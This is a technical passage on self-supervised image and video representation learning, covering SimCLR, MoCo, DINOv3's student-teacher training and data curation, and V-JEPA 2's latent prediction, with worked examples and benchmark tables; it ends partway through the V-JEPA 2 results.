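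SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), has no queue. It makes two altered views of each of 4,096 images and, for each pair, uses the other 8,190 views in the batch as decoys. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations, which runs from −1 to 1, and divides it by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a cosine of 1 for the true pair and 0 for the decoys gives the scores 2 and 0 in the example above. Those scores give the true pair a probability of 0.71 with three decoys, but only 0.0009 with 8,190. At a temperature of 0.1, the true pair scores 10 and its probability with 8,190 decoys is 0.73.

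The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a standard image network with about 24 million weights.

| Method | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | ResNet-50 | 60.6% |
| Improved CPC | ResNet-50 | 63.8% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.3% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50, four times as wide | 76.5% |

The last figure matched a ResNet-50 trained with labels, but the network that reached it had nearly 16 times as many weights. SimCLR also made a small number of labels more useful. When Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on about 13 labelled photographs per category, the correct category was among its top five guesses 75.5% of the time if it had first been trained with SimCLR, and 48.4% if it had not.

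The move to crops also let researchers use any ordinary image network, with no special design for patches, which made the encoder easier to reuse. MoCo's encoder did better than one trained on ImageNet's labels in seven tasks that involved finding or outlining objects. On a strict measure of how precisely a detector places boxes around objects, it scored 62.6, against 58.8 for the label-trained encoder. It was worse at labelling every pixel on one of the two datasets tested. Training on 940 million Instagram photographs instead of ImageNet helped a little on almost every task. However, the photographs came from about 1,500 hashtags related to ImageNet's categories, so human descriptions had helped to select them.

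The drawbacks are that the network no longer predicts what comes next, and that a person has to decide in advance which changes to an image it should ignore.

### Easy ways to find the match

Picking the true candidate is useful training only if there is no easy way to do it. Two crops of the same photograph tend to have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a colour histogram is enough to tell images apart. A network could therefore match crops by colour and learn nothing about objects. Strong random recolouring prevents this. When they raised its strength from an eighth to full, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

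Another route, harder to spot, was through layers in many networks that rescale each value using the average over a batch. These averages leaked information about which images had been processed together. With such layers, MoCo reached a low loss but learned poor representations until the program shuffled the images between processors.

A model that does better at the matching game therefore doesn't necessarily have a better representation. Raising SimCLR's temperature from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered its matching accuracy from 90.5% to 87.8% but raised its probe score from 59.7% to 64.4%. PredNet's accuracy at predicting pixels was a similarly unreliable guide to the quality of its representation.

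### How close the loss comes to a supervised one

Contrastive learning treats photographs of two different dogs as a mismatch, yet oddly it ends up grouping dogs together. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that its label-free loss is close to a supervised loss that also matches two views of one image but uses labels to leave out every decoy from the same class as that image.

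With 1,000 equally common classes, a random decoy shares the image's class about 1 time in 1,000, so leaving those decoys out hardly changes anything. With ten equally common classes, it happens about 1 time in 10, so leaving them out matters more.

The proof is short. It uses a variant of InfoNCE in which the sum runs over the decoys only, without the true pair, and the scores are plain cosines. Let S be the sum of exp(s) over the decoys of the same class and D the sum over the decoys of other classes. The label-free loss has S + D in its denominator and the supervised loss has D, so for each image the difference between them is log(1 + S/D). This is never negative. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, every term in these sums lies between 1/e and e. With C balanced classes, there are at most 1/(C − 1) times as many terms in S as in D. The difference is therefore at most

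log(1 + e² / (C − 1))

| Balanced classes | Chance that a decoy shares the class | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 | 0.599 |
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.0074 |

The losses of any two encoders on the same data can differ by at most 4 in this set-up, so a gap of 0.599 is substantial and one of 0.0074 is not. The theorem holds for any network, data and augmentations, provided the largest class is a small share of the data. If one class made up half the data, the limit would be log(1 + e²), or about 2.13.

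It also needs the scores to stay within a narrow range. Dividing the cosines by a temperature τ replaces e² with e^(2/τ). At a temperature of 0.1, where SimCLR's probe did best, the limit for 1,000 classes is about 13.1, which guarantees very little. The real gap will usually be far smaller, because the limit assumes every same-class decoy looks identical to the image and every other decoy looks as different as possible. But a good encoder makes images of the same class more alike, so the gap should grow somewhat as training succeeds.

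The experimental results are consistent with this. Luthra and colleagues trained SimCLR-style networks on random subsets of the classes in three image collections, drawing five subsets for each number of classes. The gap shrank as the number of classes rose and widened slightly during training, but always stayed below the limit. They also trained one network on each loss, and the label-free network reached a supervised loss close to that of the other network.

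The accuracies were further apart. With the probe trained on 100 labelled images per class, the label-free network scored 86.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the network trained on the supervised loss scored 95.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they scored 61.7% and 73.7%. The larger number of classes brought the losses much closer together, but the accuracy gap grew from 9.3 to 12.0 percentage points.

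They explain the linear probe's success by the direction in which each class is spread out. Images of dogs can have widely scattered representations, and a weighted sum can still separate them from cats as long as little of that scatter lies along the line between the average dog and average cat representations. Label-free training reduced the total scatter only modestly, but reduced the scatter along these lines by about a factor of ten. The guarantee they derived from this is weak. With 500 labelled examples per class, it puts the error on two-class problems below 45%, where guessing gives 50%.

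*Understanding Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025) works in the opposite direction. It starts from a supervised objective, approximates it without labels, and arrives at a loss much like InfoNCE. The link between supervised and contrastive training therefore doesn't depend on one particular proof.

### Whether the representations stay close

Training on two losses that are close in value can still produce different networks. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti tested this in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025; ICLR 2026). They trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights, on the same batches and with the same augmentations, so that only the loss differed. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the two networks matched in which images they represented as similar.

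On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the agreement was 0.87 after 1,000 passes through the data. A third network, trained on a loss that also pulls images of the same class together, reached an agreement of only 0.043 with the label-free one. In one comparison, the first two networks' weights ended up 85.7 degrees apart, almost a right angle, while their representations of one class were 27.8 degrees apart. This is possible because many different settings of the weights can produce similar representations.

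*Self-Supervised Learning Supervised Learning* (Galanti and Luthra, 2026) reports similar results after 300 passes. For a ResNet-50, agreement was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. For a vision transformer, a quite different type of network, it was within 0.02 of these values.

Agreement fell when training went on much longer. The follow-up also includes a mathematical guarantee that the representations stay close, but Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that in large-scale training it can become too loose to be informative after the first few passes through the data. Agreement was highest at a temperature of 1, which gave the worst probe accuracy of the four temperatures tested with cosine similarity in the SimCLR paper. The closely related supervised loss is also not the best way to use labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a linear probe scored 44.6% on the label-free network, 45.8% on one trained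 with that loss and 52.6% on one trained as an ordinary classifier.

### Where the classes come from

The theorem holds for any labels. If someone divided ImageNet's photographs at random into 1,000 equal-sized classes, the label-free loss would be just as close to the supervised loss for those classes. The encoder doesn't learn to group images by random class, so closeness to a supervised loss can't be the reason it groups dogs with dogs.

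An encoder can also reach a low supervised loss without grouping images by class. Luthra and colleagues proved that the loss is lowest when the encoder gives all the images in a class the same representation and spreads the classes evenly. Another encoder might recognise two views of the same image but make every image equally different from every other, so that two dogs are no more alike than a dog and a lorry. If its representation has enough dimensions to allow this, its supervised loss with 1,000 classes is only about 0.001 above the minimum.

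The classes must therefore come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidates are the network's design and the augmentations. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) states the usual assumption that two altered views of an image keep its meaning. One proposed mechanism is augmentation overlap. Tight crops of two different dogs may both show only fur. If each crop has to match the rest of its own photograph, the two photographs end up near each other. This groups images by class only if crops overlap more within classes than between them.

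Neither assumption is safe for every kind of data. ImageNet's photographs mostly show one prominent object, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing. In a photograph of a cluttered kitchen, one crop may contain a kettle and the other a window. Recolouring a dog leaves it recognisable as a dog, but recolouring a ripe banana can make it look unripe. If the categories depend on a property that the augmentation changes, training removes the information needed to tell them apart.

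Chen and colleagues measured this removal in SimCLR, which places a small extra network between the encoder and the loss and discards it after training. When the augmentations included rotation, a classifier could recover an image's rotation 67.6% of the time from the representation before this network, but only 25.6% of the time from its output, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the information loss happens in the extra network, and using the representation before it instead of its output raised probe accuracy by more than ten points.

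The effect on real categories is harder to pin down. With both networks at the largest size, a linear probe on SimCLR's encoder scored 8 points lower than one on a supervised encoder for bird species and nearly 9 points lower for car models. SimCLR scored slightly higher on flowers, where colour should matter as much as anywhere. Part of the difficulty is that Chen and colleagues chose cropping and recolouring from many combinations of augmentations because the pair gave the best linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet's labels therefore influenced what the encoder would learn to ignore.

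## DINOv3: image recognition without labels

SimCLR and MoCo prevent collapse by training the encoder to tell each image apart from thousands of others. Some of the most accurate label-free image encoders now come from a family that doesn't need these comparisons, Meta's DINO (2021), DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025). In this family, one network learns to match the output of a second network that received a different view of the same photograph. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest member, which has 6.7 billion weights. A linear probe on its frozen representations classifies 88.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 48.7% for CPC in 2018.

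### A student and a teacher

DINOv3 is a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches 16 pixels wide and produces one representation for each patch and one for the whole image. Training uses two copies of the network. Backpropagation adjusts the weights of one copy, the student. The other, the teacher, supplies the targets, and its weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

For each photograph, the program cuts out two large crops and eight small ones and alters their colours. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all ten. The program compares the student's output for each small crop with the teacher's output for each large one, and the student's output for each large crop with the teacher's output for the other. That makes 18 comparisons per photograph, 16 of which require the student to match the teacher's output for most of the scene using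 only a small piece of it.

A small extra network turns the whole-image representation into scores for about 256,000 prototypes. These work like the categories of a classifier, except that nobody defines them. The program converts the scores to probabilities, as in CPC, and computes

DINO loss = −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ

Here tₖ is the teacher's probability for prototype k and sₖ is the student's. This would be the ordinary loss of a supervised classifier if tₖ were 1 for the correct category and 0 for all the others, but here the teacher's probabilities take the place of the label.

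A second loss, called iBOT after the 2021 method that introduced it, does the same for patches. In about half of the large crops, the program hides between 10% and 50% of the patches from the student but not from the teacher. For each hidden patch, the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities over another list of about 96,000 prototypes. This is latent prediction, because the target comes from the teacher's representation of the patch, whereas the masked autoencoder predicts the hidden patch's pixels.

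A third term, KoLeo, spreads the representations out. It penalises a whole-image representation for lying close to its nearest neighbour in a group of 16 images. The full loss is

loss = DINO + iBOT + 0.1 × KoLeo

Backpropagation carries the resulting error down through all 40 blocks of the student. DINOv3 therefore replaces the label but keeps the full backward pass.

### What prevents collapse

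If the teacher and the student both put all their probability on the same prototype for every image, the DINO and iBOT losses are 0 but the outputs are useless. Several parts of the recipe help prevent this, and none is enough alone.

The stop-gradient is an instruction to treat the teacher's output as a fixed number when computing gradients. The two-weight network from the first section shows why this helps. Its target was the hidden unit's response to the next reading, which is 0.4 times the hidden weight. Suppose the hidden weight is again 0.5 but the output weight starts at 0.1, so the prediction is 0.05 and the target is 0.2. Without a stop-gradient, the hidden weight's gradient includes its effect on both numbers and equals 0.045, so training shrinks the weight. A positive hidden weight can never grow this way, because shrinking it shrinks the prediction and the target together, which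 narrows the gap between them. With a stop-gradient, the gradient is −0.015, and the hidden weight grows because that raises a prediction that is too low. With small training steps, the output weight reaches the correct value of 0.4 either way, but the hidden weight ends at 0.63 with the stop-gradient and at 0.40 without it.

This removes the direct incentive to collapse, but collapse can still happen. If the output weight starts at 2, as it did originally, the prediction is too high, so the hidden weight shrinks. The target shrinks with it at the next step, and the hidden weight still ends at 0.

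The teacher is updated slowly so that one bad batch has little effect on the targets. After each step, every teacher weight becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's. If a student weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 and stays there, the teacher's moves from 0.5 to 0.5001 after one step and takes about 700 steps to cover half the distance. But if the student shrinks steadily, the teacher eventually shrinks too, so averaging delays collapse but doesn't prevent it.

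Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, credit a balancing step with preventing constant outputs. DINOv3 does this balancing with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which adjusts the teacher's probabilities so that every prototype gets the same total across a batch. Suppose there are two images and two prototypes, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one image and 0.8 and 0.2 for the other. The first prototype's total is 1.7 and the second's is 0.3. The algorithm rescales the prototypes' totals until they are equal, rescales each image's probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats. The result is 0.6 and 0.4 for the first image and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, so the two images' targets now favor different prototypes. If the teacher had produced 0.9 and 0.1 for both images, balancing would have given 0.5 and 0.5 for both.

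That last case is also a collapse, since an even spread for every image carries no information either. Sharpening counteracts it by dividing the teacher's scores by a lower temperature than the student's, which concentrates the teacher's probabilities on fewer prototypes. Suppose both networks give two prototypes the scores 0.1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.05, the teacher's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At 0.1, the student's are 0.73 and 0.27. The student's first probability is 0.15 too low even though the scores match, so training widens the difference between the student's two scores. Small differences between images therefore tend to grow, while balancing stops a single prototype from getting the highest probability for every image.

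Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, trained encoders on ImageNet with parts of the recipe removed. They tested whether a patch on one object was most similar to the corresponding patch on another object of the same kind, such as the left ears of two cats. The encoder trained with both losses matched the patches correctly 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the DINO loss alone. The iBOT loss alone reached only 6.8%, even though it has its own balancing and sharpening. The patch targets apparently become meaningful only once the whole-image DINO loss has given the representation some structure.

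### Patch representations that got worse with training

Siméoni and colleagues trained the large model for a million steps of 4,096 images each. Its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose throughout, but its patch features eventually became less useful for segmentation, the task of assigning each region of an image to a category. The team measured this with a linear probe. The score for each category is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and these scores are averaged over categories. On Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation benchmark, the average peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level.

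The team traced the decline by picking one patch and mapping how similar every other patch was to it. At 200,000 steps, the similar patches lay close together and mostly on the same object. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were similar too. Over the same period, the patch representations grew more like the whole-image representation. Siméoni and colleagues concluded that the whole-image loss gradually dominates, so each patch holds more about the photograph in general and less about its own location. The evidence for this explanation is mostly that the two trends moved together, but it is plausible, and DINOv2 had shown a milder form of the same decline.

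Their repair, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier copy of the teacher, from before the decline, as a reference. The extra loss is

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S is a table with one row for each patch in the image, holding the student's representation of that patch scaled to length 1. X_G is the same table for the earlier copy. Multiplying a table by its own transpose gives the cosine similarity between every pair of patches, a grid known as a Gram matrix. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two grids. If the earlier copy gave a patch of dog and a patch of sky a similarity of 0.1, and the student now gives them 0.6, the squared difference is 0.25. The grid lists each pair twice, so this pair adds 0.5 to the loss.

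Matching only the similarities leaves the student free to keep changing. If every patch representation rotates in the same way, for instance, the grid of similarities stays the same, and so does the loss. Matching the old representations directly would have pulled the student back to its state at 200,000 steps.

The team switched this loss on after a million steps and trained for another 70,000. In a second version, the earlier copy received images at twice the resolution, and the program shrank that copy's patch map to the student's size, which smooths out stray patches. The depth column in the table gives a linear probe's error in estimating the distance to each point of an indoor scene, so lower is better.

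| | ImageNet accuracy | Pascal VOC segmentation | ADE20k segmentation | Depth error (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 million steps | 88.2% | 82.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| With Gram anchoring | 88.0% | 85.5 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| With Gram anchoring at higher resolution | 88.0% | 86.7 | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Most of the improvement on dense tasks appeared within 10,000 steps, and ImageNet accuracy barely moved. The early copy's retention of something the later model has lost may explain only part of the improvement. When the team used the copy from a million steps, whose patches had already degraded, as the reference, the higher-resolution version still reached 54.9 on ADE20k, against 55.7 with the copy from 200,000 steps. So about 4.6 of the 5.4 points gained on that benchmark didn't depend on an early reference, and probably came largely from the smoothing.

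Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* that DINOv2 and DINOv3 produce smooth patterns across the patches even when the input image is pure random noise. In a mid-sized DINOv3, 2% of the directions in the representation carry these patterns, and those directions account for 65% of the variance on real photographs. As a result, methods that find objects by grouping similar patches, without a probe, tend to group them by the pattern. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to the patch loss. An encoder trained from scratch with only the whole-image loss lost most of the pattern in its last blocks, while one trained with the patch loss kept it.

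Turning these directions down raised the mid-sized model's success at locating a main object in Pascal VOC photographs from 42.5% to 68.1%, with no further training. But Siméoni and colleagues reported 66.1% for the full-sized DINOv3 without any correction, compared with 61.1% for a small version of the original DINO. The two teams' results are not directly comparable. Lin and colleagues tested small models that Meta had trained to imitate the large one, and grouped patches by an internal quantity in the last layer. Siméoni and colleagues used the large model's outputs and searched for the best similarity threshold for each encoder.

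### Against encoders trained on labels and captions

DINOv3's strongest rivals learn from captions. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's own Perception Encoder train on a contrastive task, matching each photograph to its own caption rather than to the captions of other photographs. Captions provide weak supervision in large quantities. The largest Perception Encoder trained on 86 billion samples, compared with about 4 billion for DINOv3 (a million steps of 4,096 images).

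The table shows linear probe results for each frozen encoder. The ReaL column uses the ImageNet test photographs with corrected labels, and iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plant and animal species.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet ReaL | iNaturalist 2021 | Pascal VOC segmentation | ADE20k segmentation | Depth error (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 90.4% | 89.8% | 86.6 | 55.9 | 0.309 |
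| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 89.9% | 86.1% | 83.1 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 90.5% | 82.7% | 72.7 | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 90.4% | 87.0% | 69.2 | 38.9 | 0.590 |

The caption-trained encoders are slightly ahead on ImageNet, and the difference almost disappears with the corrected labels. On dense tasks DINOv3 is far ahead, by about 14 points over SigLIP 2 on Pascal VOC. The likely reason, according to Fu and colleagues, is that a caption describes a whole picture without indicating which patch shows which object.

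Google's ViT-22B is the best encoder trained on labels in the strict sense. It has 22 billion weights and learned from a private collection of 3 to 4 billion labelled images. It scored 89.5% on ImageNet and 90.9% on ReaL, but its team used a somewhat different procedure, so a one-point gap means little. On ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in unusual positions and places, ViT-22B scored 74.3%, DINOv3 79.0% and the Perception Encoder 80.2%.

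In the available comparisons, label training does much worse than label-free training on dense tasks such as segmentation. The first version of *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of ConvNeXt, a standard convolutional network, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other trained to imitate the large DINOv3. At the largest size, the label-trained copy led by no more than a point on ReaL, a classification benchmark, at low resolution. On ADE20k segmentation it scored 33.3, while the imitator scored 47.8. This isn't a clean test of labels, because the imitator indirectly benefited from a much larger collection of images.

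*Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) describes another comparison, on outdoor scenes. A DINOv3 model with 840 million weights scored 74.68%, and a network with 3 billion weights that the report classes as supervised scored 66.05%. All the encoders compared had the same further training on the task, but these two networks differ in design as well as in how they first learned.

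Models trained with captions do clearly better when an image contains writing. On a collection of shop and brand logos, the Perception Encoder reached 93.2% and DINOv3 86.0%, up from 52.9% for DINOv2. On traffic signs, the Perception Encoder reached 94.8% and DINOv3 87.5%. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of text in DINOv3's training, which makes it harder for the model to connect the shapes of letters with anything. Training with captions also seems to help when a language model answers questions about a picture. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of a language model and a vision encoder by their average over eleven tests, and the top nine all use versions of SigLIP 2.

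DINOv3 no longer leads every dense benchmark. Fu and colleagues, at the company Robbyant, trained LingBot-Vision, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 161 million images. It beat the much larger DINOv3 on depth (an error of 0.296 against 0.309) and on Pascal VOC (87.5 against 86.6) but trailed it on ADE20k (53.5 against 55.9).

LingBot-Vision keeps the DINO and iBOT losses and adds a boundary target. Its teacher predicts the boundaries in an image, and the program discards predicted lines that could easily have arisen by chance. It then always hides the patches that contain the remaining lines, and the student has to predict each line's distance and direction as well as the usual prototype probabilities. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, adding the boundary target cut the depth error from 0.474 to 0.446. Hiding the boundary patches without that target gave 0.481, so the gain came from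 what the student had to predict, not from which patches were hidden. No human drew any boundaries, but people decided that boundaries matter and that short straight lines describe them well, and they supplied a small frozen corner detector to start the process.

### Choosing the images

DINOv3's training images went through more selection than the phrase "without labels" suggests. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. People had already chosen what to photograph, how to frame it and whether to post it, so even this raw pool differs considerably from what a camera left running would record.

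An algorithm grouped the pool's images by similarity into a hierarchy of clusters, from 200 million small ones to 25,000 large ones. It then sampled across the clusters so that common subjects didn't crowd out rare ones, which produced a set of 1.689 billion images. The algorithm measured similarity using DINOv2, whose team had selected its training images partly by their resemblance to existing research datasets. That earlier selection probably affected this one.

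The team then retrieved another 28.5 million images that resembled those in chosen datasets, to cover concepts "relevant for downstream tasks". Finally, they added some public datasets whole, including ImageNet-1k, the collection whose categories the probe has to name. One batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet-1k. Over a million steps, that meant about 320 passes through its training photographs, while the average image from the clustered set came up about twice. Training never used the labels. But a photograph is in ImageNet because people judged it a good example of one of 1,000 categories, so their judgement still affected which images the encoder was trained on.

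Siméoni and colleagues measured the effect of selection by training the 7-billion-weight design for 200,000 steps on each of four collections. The table's last column shows how well the encoder retrieves photographs of the same Paris landmark.

| Training images | Number | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | 1.7 billion | 84.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 63.3 |
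| Clustering only | 1.7 billion | 85.4% | 72.3% | 81.3% | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 139 million | 86.7% | 70.7% | 86.0% | 82.7 |
| Full mix | 1.7 billion | 87.2% | 72.8% | 87.0% | 85.9 |

Selecting the training images accounts for little of the ImageNet result. Training on a random sample of Instagram images already gives 84.8% accuracy, more than eight points above the widest SimCLR network, so most of that accuracy clearly comes from the training signal. Selection matters more for identifying species. The full mix cut the error on iNaturalist from 29.9% to 13.0%, presumably because a random sample contains few close-ups of beetles and mosses. The retrieved collection beat the random one on every test with about a twelfth of the images.

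These numbers don't separate the effects of clustering and retrieval. Clustering balances the subjects without targeting any particular benchmark, and it alone added 11 points on iNaturalist. Retrieval targets particular datasets, so it is closer to supervision. Fu and colleagues used retrieval for LingBot-Vision, and their query datasets included ADE20k, Pascal VOC and NYUv2, on which they later reported its results. They used only the images, not the annotations, but the training data still came to resemble the benchmarks.

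### Crops and checkpoints

Like SimCLR, DINOv3 relies on two crops of one photograph usually showing related things. The theorem that ties contrastive losses to supervised ones doesn't apply to it, though, because its main losses have no decoys. The best crop size depends on the task. Sunagad and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of crops that covered a fixed share of the image. Accuracy at naming photographs was highest when each crop covered 40% of the image, while accuracy at matching parts of objects, and on dense tasks generally, was highest between 60% and 72%. Removing the small crops also reduced accuracy far more at naming than at matching.

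Choosing the crop size by ImageNet score therefore produces an encoder that is good at naming objects but somewhat worse at locating their parts. The data alone can't determine which ability matters more.

Labelled benchmarks also guided other decisions about DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues chose constant training settings partly so that they could continue "as long as downstream performance continues to improve", which they measured with labelled tests. They also used segmentation scores on images that people had annotated region by region to detect the decline in patch quality and to choose which earlier copy of the teacher to use for Gram anchoring.

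Picking the best of 1,000 recipes by a benchmark score passes on at most 10 bits of information about the labels, about as much as one ImageNet label contains, whereas the 1.28 million training labels contain up to about 13 million bits. By that measure, the recipe was almost entirely free of labels. But a few bits can have a large effect when they determine which differences between images the encoder ignores in every photograph it processes. Retrieval passes on far more than a few bits, since every query image is an example of something people thought worth collecting.

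In practice, selecting images takes far less human work than labelling them. At one second per image, one person would need more than 50 years without a break to label 1.689 billion images. Clustering and retrieval instead required computing time and a set of existing datasets. This is a good argument against labels but a weaker one against captions, because people have already written captions for billions of images on the web.

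DINOv3's method is strongest for images that have no captions. Siméoni and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-weight model on 493 million satellite images, sampled at random rather than chosen to resemble a benchmark, using almost the same settings they had developed for web photographs. With an additional network trained on laser measurements, the satellite model estimated the height of trees in France with an average error of 2.02 metres, compared with 2.42 for an earlier self-supervised satellite encoder. However, the model trained on web photographs did slightly better on tests of classifying what is on the ground (averaging 81.6 against 81.1) and outlining it (75.9 against 75.0).

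## V-JEPA 2: predicting hidden parts of a video from the rest

DINOv3 learns from single photographs, so its training contains no information about how things move. Meta has also trained a family of encoders on video, called V-JEPA (video joint-embedding predictive architecture). *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first version, which learned from latent prediction alone. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a larger version on more than a million hours of video and then used it to control a robot arm.

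### What the network has to predict

The program cuts a video clip into patches, each 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep, and removes some of them. The encoder processes only the patches that remain. A smaller network, the predictor, receives the encoder's output along with markers that give the positions of the missing patches, and it outputs a representation for each one. The targets come from a teacher network, which processes the complete clip. The loss is

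loss = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing and y is the complete clip. E is the encoder, P the predictor, Δ the position markers, Ē the teacher and sg the stop-gradient. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the teacher represents a hidden patch as (0.5, −0.2) and the predictor outputs (0.3, 0.1), that patch adds 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 to the loss. Visible patches add nothing. The largest encoder represents each patch with 1,408 numbers instead of two.

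Backpropagation carries the error through the predictor and the whole encoder. As in DINOv3, the teacher is a slow average of the encoder. V-JEPA 2 doesn't use DINOv3's prototypes, balancing or sharpening, so it relies on the slow average and the stop-gradient to prevent collapse.

This gap-filling task differs from forecasting because the encoder receives patches from later frames as well as earlier ones. If a ball rolls through a hidden region, the network can often work out its path from where it comes out. Elman's network and PredNet received only past inputs. After training, engineers can still use V-JEPA 2's predictor to forecast by giving it the position of a future frame, as several of the tests below do.

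### The case for latent targets

Yann LeCun argued for this design in a 2022 position paper, and Assran and colleagues repeat his argument. Much of a video is unpredictable, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, and a network that predicts pixels is penalised for getting these details wrong. Other things are predictable, such as the path of a moving object. If the network predicts a representation instead, the encoder can keep the path and leave out the grass.

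Latent prediction solves the problem of unpredictable details only when the encoder drops them. In the example of the ball that may roll left or right, suppose the teacher represents the scene with one number, which is 1 if a ball is present. The target is then 1 whichever way the ball rolls, so a perfect prediction is possible. If a second number records the side, 0 for left and 1 for right, the target is (1, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half, and no single prediction can have an average error below 0.5.

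Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) argue in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* that a predictor that gives only one answer discards other plausible ones. For example, if a photograph shows pavement, a parked car and open sky, the hidden region could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. LeCun's original plan had an extra variable to represent whatever the visible part leaves open, but V-JEPA uses a fixed position marker instead. Their version, S-JEPA, draws the variable at random from a distribution that depends on the visible patches. On ImageNet photographs, it produced slightly different, plausible completions and a map of where its predictions were likely to be wrong. It also classified images better than the fixed version. They tested it only on still images, not on predicting the future in video.

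A second difficulty is that the loss doesn't separate grass from important things that are hard to predict. The encoder presumably drops details because the loss favors only features that help prediction, so it might also drop a small object that moves erratically. Experiments are needed to check whether the encoder keeps the right things.

### A million hours, unevenly sampled

V-JEPA 2's training set has 22 million samples, and its largest encoder has about a billion weights. Nearly all the hours of video come from a YouTube collection, but that collection supplied less than a fifth of the clips drawn during training.

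| Source | Samples | Hours | Share of training draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| General YouTube video | 19 million | 1.6 million | 18.8% |
| YouTube tutorials (HowTo100M) | 1.1 million | 134,000 | 31.8% |
| Kinetics, clips of human actions | 733,000 | 614 | 18.8% |
| Something-Something v2 | 168,000 | 168 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1 million | none | 25.0% |

Assran and colleagues set these shares by manual tuning. At these shares, each Something-Something clip came up about 34 times as often as each general YouTube clip. Something-Something, the collection of action clips on which Rane and colleagues tested PredNet, is also the benchmark for V-JEPA 2's best-known result. The team trained without its labels or test videos, but the network still trained heavily on that kind of clip.

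The team also filtered the general YouTube video by retrieval, as DINOv3's team did. They kept scenes that resembled the training videos of Kinetics, Something-Something, COIN (a set of instructional videos) and Epic-Kitchens, all of which they later used as tests. An encoder with 300 million weights averaged 1.4 points higher over six classification tasks when it trained on the filtered video instead of the unfiltered video. Tripling the number of weights added about as much, 1.5 points, and nearly tripling the length of training added 0.8.

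### Motion, appearance and the next second

The table gives the accuracy of attentive probes on frozen encoders. The first two benchmarks depend on motion, while most Kinetics actions are recognisable from a single frame.

| Encoder | Learned from | Something-Something v2 | Diving-48 | Kinetics-400 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video, latent targets | 77.3% | 90.2% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
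| VideoMAEv2 | Video, pixel targets | 56.1% | not reported | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| DINOv2 | Photographs | 50.7% | 82.5% | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captioned photographs | 49.9% | 75.3% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder | Captioned photographs | 55.4% | 76.9% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| InternVideo2 | Mainly captioned video | 69.7% | 86.4% | 89.4% | 85.8% |

V-JEPA 2 received higher-resolution input than the others. At the common resolution it scored 75.3% on Something-Something and 84.6% on ImageNet, so its lead on motion doesn't depend on resolution. The VideoMAEv2 figures come from an earlier paper with a somewhat different probe. On ImageNet, V-JEPA 2 trails the caption-trained photograph encoders by two or three points. The comparison includes no encoder trained on ImageNet-style labels, but the label-trained ViT-22B had already reached 89.5% with a simpler linear probe.

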